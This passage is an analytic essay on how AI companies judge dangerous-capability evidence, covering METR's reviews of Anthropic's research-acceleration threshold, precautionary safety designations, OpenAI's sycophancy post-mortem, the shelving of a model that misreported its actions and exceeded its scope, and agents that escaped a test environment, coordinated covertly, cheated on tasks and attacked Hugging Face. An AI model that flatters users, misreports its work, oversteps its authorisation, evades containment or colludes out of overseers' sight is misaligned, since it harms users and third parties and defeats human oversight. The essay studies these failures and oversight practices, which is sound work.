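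Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, although they had taken 19% longer. That error would lead employees to overrate a model, so it doesn't suggest that the survey missed a dangerous one. METR was concerned that people's impressions are unreliable, especially about how far a model they have barely used could improve with stronger elicitation.

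### Agreement on the risk, but not on the argument

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of any credible account of the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

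Anthropic did not have those months of public use when it released the model, but it may have had better evidence than it published. METR found that some of the private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look meaningfully lower. People who work with a model every day may have good reason to think it is nowhere near able to replace a colleague. If so, the release decision rested mostly on a prior belief that the model was unlikely to have this capability, and the survey made that belief look like a measurement.

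METR also objected to how Anthropic inferred risk from capability. A model could make AI progress much faster without fully automating research, for example by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results while people still choose the research direction. The threshold was meant to catch that acceleration, so even a perfect survey on whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have left part of the risk unexamined.

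### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic assessed some later models partly by comparing them with stronger ones. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026), Anthropic judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5 in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026). This sensibly avoids repeating expensive work, because a weaker model is unlikely to have a dangerous capability that a stronger one lacks. But any error in the assessment of the strongest model then carries over to the others.

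By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold itself, along with other parts of its scaling policy, according to its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. Zinner (2026) explains the new wording in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it, even if no single model does, if it observes or expects that the pace at which its models improve will double.

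A doubling means that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Doubling each researcher's output may speed up progress much less, for example if researchers write code twice as fast but still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Automation of research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

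The new threshold answers METR's objection, since a company can meet it while people still direct the research. It is also harder to measure than whether one model can do a job, because the company has to estimate a change in pace from a trend over several models and also estimate what caused the change.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in its August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a security blogger's reading of the document, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating because the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

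Anthropic had expressed more doubt in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low, but that it also wrote "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It said that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

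In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A gap of 0.03 is far too small to measure, so the public statement was accurate but gave readers the false impression that the models were some distance from the threshold.

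The estimates then went up as the data changed:

| Source of the estimate, 2026 | Pace of progress as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | just under 2, plausibly more |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku system card | about 1.7 |
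| METR, from benchmark scores up to October | 1.9 (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement for October | about 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

The two system-card figures come from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). He attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the confidence interval for METR's benchmark estimate and lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

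The rows of the table also use different methods and baselines. METR's benchmark figure compares progress since October 2025 with progress before then. Anthropic's policy compares progress with what the company would expect without a significant contribution from AI. If AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025, METR's multiple is too low for Anthropic's purpose.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8, treated as a rough probability distribution, gives close to an even chance that the true multiple is above two. The developer in the earlier example, which held back at 17%, would have treated the threshold as crossed unless it had strong evidence that AI was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Outsiders can't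 check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

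Staff surveys had not become a better guide. In METR's informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true and carried through to results, models would be improving far more than twice as fast. Some of the difference may come from bottlenecks such as computing power, and some from people overrating the help they get.

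### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's reports. Zinner compared three successive versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the first, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

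A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model and the prospectus's concerns the company's progress. But a customer who read only the system card would have formed a very different impression from an investor who read only the prospectus.

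Acting on expectations lets a company add safeguards earlier. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the company has built the models, and by then it may have needed the extra safeguards for months. But nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. There is less reason to suspect wishful thinking here than if the forecast had kept a model below a threshold, because this forecast made the company more cautious.

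It is not yet clear what the determination will require of Anthropic, which said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its policy for this stage includes recording all critical AI-development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models pursue the goals they should.

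### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic had applied a stricter burden of proof in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

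The precaution required money and effort but did not stop the launch. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. It also added classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a research version that increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The figures for Opus 4 may have been different.

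Such a designation protects people only if the safeguards work. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap led the company to revise an earlier rating of its chemical and biological risk, and it could have remained open even if the threshold decision was correct.

OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, reached the High level, but it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High. This inconvenienced some users, because OpenAI sent requests that looked risky to a less capable model, and security professionals had to apply for trusted access to avoid this. OpenAI also delayed full access for outside developers who wanted to build the model into their own software.

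The designation also drew criticism that OpenAI may not have expected. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals once it reached High in cybersecurity, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Whoever is right, a company that expects a cautious label to be used against it has a reason to avoid the label. Regulators could weaken that incentive by treating the failure to designate a model whose capabilities are in doubt at least as severely as the failure to apply the safeguards a designation requires.

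GPT-6 Astra was the most disruptive case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Meanwhile, it interrupted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Some of this delay followed from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. When OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

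The Astra case shows the value of acting when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have worked with a Critical model for almost a month under weaker controls. But one confirmed case doesn't show how often such suspicions are right. OpenAI did not confirm its suspicion about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had not confirmed its suspicion about Opus 4 when it acted.

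Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, the company would have counted its research threshold as passed by August 2026, because it privately thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. Anthropic may have acted differently because the 2025 safeguards were nearly ready and mainly affected a narrow range of requests, while the measures for automated research were less developed and would affect the company's own work. If developers apply the cautious rule only when it disrupts them little, it will fail where a delay would hurt them most. These few cases can't establish that developers apply it this way.

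A developer that treats a model as High as a precaution, without proof, also has less reason to find out whether it really is. Once all its strong models get the same label, the label no longer distinguishes them, and the next decision is whether a model is Critical, a level for which tests are harder to build. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months.

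### Reports that do not support their conclusions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results and conclude that their models' capabilities are not too dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the models often seem to perform well on these tests, and that the companies usually don't explain why the results indicate safety.

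Stein-Perlman gives OpenAI's o3 model as an example. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to, but below, its High threshold in biology. The company reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of why a model with those results was still below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

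Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a related gap. It gave scores from multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance, so readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe. Stein-Perlman also argued that developers elicited their models' capabilities poorly and disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate how much capability they had missed.

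A developer can name in advance the score that would change its mind, even though companies can reasonably object that some details would help people build weapons and that safety depends on judgement as well as scores. Anthropic named such scores for some research tasks, so outsiders could see that Opus 4.6 had passed them. Anthropic then had to find another basis for its conclusion in public, where METR could criticise it. Developers can avoid this embarrassment by never stating what a score means.

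METR's review of Opus 4.6 supports Stein-Perlman's criticism in a case where the conclusion was probably right. An unsupported claim can still be true, and for one model the missing support may not matter. But readers can't distinguish a developer that is right for unpublished reasons from one that is merely confident. Fuller reports don't automatically solve this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that in the long August report Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

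### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark, no longer measured the coding ability of the best models. The audit raises the question of selective scrutiny in another form. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each one, and automated tests check it. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having programmers screen out faulty problems from an earlier version.

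OpenAI audited a non-random sample of 138 problems, 27.6% of the total, that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and others checked for features that the problem description had not mentioned.

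The auditors seem to have checked only the unwelcome results. They could find cases where a model had wrongly failed, but they did not examine the other 362 problems in the same way, so they could not tell how often a model had wrongly passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked for wrongful passes and found that weak tests had raised reported success rates by about six percentage points. OpenAI also had something to gain from retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the top published score, about 81%.

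There is a good case, however, for OpenAI's choice to review only problems that models had failed. The best models already solved most of the benchmark, so future gains could come only from the problems they still failed. If those were faulty, a higher score would no longer mean better programming. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could never pass any of them honestly, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The real limit is higher, because a flawed test may still accept some correct solutions. Even so, reviewing the failures was an efficient way to find out how much further scores could rise. With a random sample of the same size, the engineers would have spent most of their time on problems the models already solved.

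OpenAI also showed that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could sometimes recall a fix instead of working it out. This suggested that their scores were too high, and a company that wanted only to excuse its models' failures would have had little reason to report it. OpenAI recommended that developers stop using the benchmark, which is more defensible than deleting the faulty problems and announcing a higher score.

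The audit supports retiring the benchmark, but it does not show that models program better than their scores indicate. To show that, OpenAI would have needed the same engineers to review a random sample of the solutions that passed. Correcting only the wrongly failed problems makes a model look more capable. That helps a company sell a programming tool, but it also makes the company more cautious if it uses the same score to decide whether the model is near a dangerous threshold.

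## What post-mortems, a shelved release and a lawsuit show about warnings inside AI companies

System cards include many of the results behind a release decision, but rarely the doubts that managers discounted or the alerts that somebody examined and closed. Such warnings usually become public only after something has gone wrong. Two of the most detailed accounts are OpenAI's post-mortems of a bad ChatGPT update in 2025 and of an attack by its own agents in 2026.

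### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

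OpenAI had collected several kinds of evidence before the launch. It ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. In A/B tests, it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Staff who specialised in model behaviour also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".

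The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk.

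OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

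In most conflicts between a metric and a plan, people look for reasons to doubt the metric. Here the metrics supported the launch, and the only opposition was an impression that nobody could quantify. OpenAI could treat that impression as weaker evidence than the metrics without finding a fault in it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks researchers are especially prone to this because they are trained to improve measurable scores. When they have many scores, they can easily assume that the scores cover everything important.

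The experts' impression may have been better evidence than the A/B tests. OpenAI had recently started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B tests also used those ratings. If users like a flattering model as much as a good one, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model is sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't say how often experts feel uneasy about an update, but if, for example, they feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of good ones, their unease triples the odds that an update is sycophantic. A 10% chance then becomes 25%. A precise measurement can therefore be weaker evidence than a vague impression if it measures the wrong thing.

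OpenAI also put the burden of proof on the testers. It asked whether to withhold the update, which made launching the default. The *Challenger* engineers were in a similar position, because they had to show that a launch was unsafe. Delaying a routine update would probably have done little harm, and a few days might have been enough to find out what was bothering the testers. But OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, so it had some reason to think a mistake would not do much damage.

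Hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. Lambert points out that new models often behave oddly and that the cause can be very hard to find. A company that blocked every update an expert felt uneasy about might block many good ones. Lambert also thinks the model became sycophantic because of an error in training and evaluation. He rejects the suspicion, common among people he knows in AI, that OpenAI did it on purpose to keep users engaged. His view rests partly on conversations with people who train model behaviour at several companies. Those people may be right, but they would also have reason to deny such a motive.

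Sycophancy can do serious harm. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises a complaint by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that GPT-4o fostered a sycophantic psychological dependence in him, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. Their claims cover months of use before the April update, so they aren't evidence of what that update did, but they suggest why a company shouldn't treat a model's personality as a matter of taste.

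After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI still has a lot of discretion, because it did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objection is serious enough.

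In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported employees' claims that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. If the employees were right, the schedule limited how much evidence the company could collect in 2024, unlike in 2025, when it had a useful warning but gave it too little weight.

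### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model had improved at difficult tasks but did worse on some safety metrics. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

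The model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It could also continue a task without asking the user's permission and try to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become better at avoiding "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. These results may be connected, because a model that tries harder to get past obstacles has more opportunities to do something the user didn't authorise. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honest reporting (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

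The comparison with the previous model probably made the results harder to dismiss. A grader that is too strict will usually mark both models down, so the difference between their scores may be informative even if neither score is accurate. To explain the difference away, a team would need a fault that affected only the new model. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling about one update, with no such comparison to support it.

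OpenAI shelved an October launch at a commercially bad time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI did not lose its whole investment, because it planned to train the underlying model further for later versions. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

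Much about the decision is also still private. Jain explained it, but the news reports don't name who made it or give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. They contain no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was, how many tests it failed, or whether OpenAI had set its standard for release before it saw the results. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so holding a model back may leave less public evidence than releasing it.

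The shelving fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and in 2026 poor results on honest reporting helped stop a launch. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A model that misreported its actions would have been especially embarrassing that month. The case shows that a developer can heed an unwelcome safety metric to its own disadvantage, but OpenAI might have decided differently with less public attention.

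### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Much of that attention followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. It had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that its staff had noticed related behaviour several times in the six weeks before the incident.

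| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to | An internal team observed this, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in ExploitGym using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
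| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software service, which had crashed under their activity | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert.

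OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This cautious admission does not mean that anyone should have acted differently on what they knew at the time. When WIRED asked why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not told the executives in charge of security, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

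The on-call staff may have had a reasonable excuse on 27 June. ExploitGym asks agents to find and exploit security flaws in an assigned target, so people monitoring it should expect some activity that would be alarming elsewhere. But the responders had found the agents communicating and using a shared service to move around the network, which was not part of the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

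On 5 July OpenAI took the warning more seriously, but it mostly responded by repairing the software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company did not yet understand what the message board and internet access implied about containing its models. Closing a known hole is a good response to a software fault, but it is less useful against agents that have learned to search for holes, because they may find another. OpenAI could have kept the tests offline until it knew why the agents had behaved this way, though this would have delayed its measurements.

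OpenAI's staff also held different pieces of the evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents are about to cause a serious breach, and each of three independent warnings is three times as likely before a breach as at other times. Someone who sees one warning should raise the chance to about 3%, and may reasonably let the test continue. Someone who sees all three should raise it to about 21%. The real warnings were probably related, so seeing all of them should have raised the chance by less, but several people can still each make a defensible decision while the company as a whole makes a bad one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May that models were reaching the internet, but one team knew, and that doesn't mean the people with authority to stop the tests did.

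Other signs were in OpenAI's records, but nobody seems to have understood them in time. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. A test needs some unsolved tasks to avoid saturation, so the number alone was not alarming. However, the agents rarely gave up, and some took increasingly risky steps when they couldn't find an honest solution. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198. It also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved.

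OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the default seems to have been the opposite, with the test continuing unless someone could justify stopping it.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible but not a fair test, because the company adjusted its monitors during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system benefited from that work, it may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's report also includes no false-alarm rate for the monitors. If they constantly page staff over harmless activity, staff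 may start to assume by default that an alert is false.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't show how well OpenAI handled the warnings. It covers mainly 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings, and excludes OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

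METR also disclosed that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. These disclosures make their account of the agents more credible, but people who cite the report as an independent check on OpenAI's management overstate what METR attempted.

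### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It is asking the court for an order against the alleged practices, the return of money lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court has ruled on these claims.

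The allegation most relevant to warnings is that OpenAI disregarded signs that its agents had escaped. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the claim as OpenAI having "ignored obvious signs", while CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes signs that it "ignored or missed". A company that missed a sign may need better monitoring and communication, but one that understood the sign and continued anyway took a deliberate risk. OpenAI's account suggests that its security leaders missed the message board. What the on-call staff understood on 27 June is less clear, because they had found the board and still advised that the test could continue. Their messages from that day would be better evidence than either side's summary.

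California also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. The warnings make it hard to argue that nobody could have imagined an escape, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted that the agents would attack another company or find new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the old ones.

California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. "Loss of control" could cover events of very different severity, not only successful attacks. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information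 and redacted messages. If this is accurate, neither the state nor outsiders can judge the other 50 or more incidents.

California also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In August OpenAI had said it was still building automatic termination of tests. If the state's timing is right, OpenAI's new safeguards had improved its detection of such behaviour more than its ability to stop it.

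OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Its spokesperson cited the technical report, the independent report, warnings to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, and objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. Those disclosures support the argument that the problem is difficult, but neither they nor the independent report show whether OpenAI handled its own warnings properly.

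Bonta's office is trying to win a case, so it has reason to describe the warnings as obvious and the company as reckless. OpenAI has reason to emphasise hindsight and the changes it has made. It chose what to put in its post-mortems, and it published both after the failures had become public, when it would have been hard to stay silent. A company is under less pressure to explain a bad override that harms nobody. The lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence than either side has offered voluntarily, if a court makes OpenAI hand over internal records. It might also lead other developers to record fewer incidents, since the state is using OpenAI's own count against the company.

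### The warnings nobody counts

Even a complete list of the 80 or more incidents would, like an inquiry after a disaster, leave out the alerts that staff rightly dismissed. If the incidents came from 100 alerts of the same kind, continuing a test after an alert would normally be reckless. If they came from 100,000, staff who continued would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and the case for stopping would depend on how bad the rare failures could be.

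The same figures are missing for expert testers. OpenAI could count how often testers felt uneasy about an update, how often it launched anyway, and how often users later found a serious problem. For severe alerts under its 30-minute rule, it could record which ones staff dismissed, which led to a pause and which proved real. It still wouldn't know what would have happened if the paused tests had continued, but it could reduce that uncertainty by repeating a sample of them in a more secure environment.

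## Rules fixed before the results are known

Before testing a model, a developer can write down how it will interpret the results, what each result will require and who may make exceptions. These rules can influence the decision itself, whereas a count of dismissed warnings only helps a company judge later alerts. The hiring experiment, in which people stopped favouring men once they had committed to their criteria, suggests that committing in advance can work. Six rules of this kind would each make one way of dismissing an unwelcome result harder, though a determined company could get round any of them.

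Most published policies are looser than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could commit to much more without inventing new practices. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do.

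### Thresholds with a safety margin

Suppose again that a developer will add safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 16 hours, and that its test is accurate only to within a factor of three. If the model scores 11 hours, there is about a 25% chance that it is past the threshold, yet the developer can truthfully say that the score was below it. A safety margin removes that justification for waiting by requiring the developer to add safeguards at a lower score.

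To set the lower score, the developer first decides what chance of being past the threshold it will accept. Under the same assumptions as before, the score at which it must act is:

trigger = threshold / *k*^(*z*/1.96)

Here *k* is the factor within which the test is accurate 95% of the time, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the accepted chance. A developer that regards a harmful release as five times as bad as a needless delay would accept a chance of one in six, which makes *z* about 0.97. The trigger is then 9.3 hours, so the model that scored 11 needs the safeguards. If the test were accurate to within 20%, the trigger would be 14.6 hours, so a developer that dislikes acting so early has a reason to build a better test.

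The margin must also cover progress before the next test. If the horizon doubles every four months and the developer tests every two months, the horizon could grow by a factor of 1.4 between tests, which lowers the trigger from 9.3 hours to 6.6.

A developer can get around a margin most easily by setting the original threshold too high or overstating the test's accuracy. Outsiders can't check for either unless the developer publishes how much risk it accepts, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies below 25% on defining this. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A margin is also useless on a saturated test, where every new model exceeds the trigger.

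### When an inconclusive result counts as a warning

When a test is inconclusive, the developer's plan usually goes ahead. Under a burden-of-proof rule, the developer instead treats the model as past the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The rule needs a definition of "shows". Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on some dangerous task, and the developer must rule out that rate at 95% confidence. By the earlier formula, that takes 29 attempts with no successes. If the model succeeds once, it takes 46 attempts in total. A company that tests too little can't proceed under this rule, whereas under the usual default, testing less lets it find fewer problems and proceed sooner.

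The rule causes more false alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, a test is inconclusive for 40% of both the dangerous and the safe models. Holding back all 400 delays 360 safe models in order to stop 40 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful release is more than nine times as bad as a needless delay. But extra safeguards may be less of a burden than delay. If they prevent the harm with a quarter of the burden, the break-even ratio falls from nine to 2.25. The rule therefore works best when the developer has prepared the safeguards in advance.

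A company can evade a rule fixed in advance by accepting weak evidence as conclusive. Anthropic, for example, relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees to place Claude Opus 4.6 below the research threshold. If the rule had specified the number and kind of trials required, that evidence would have counted as inconclusive.

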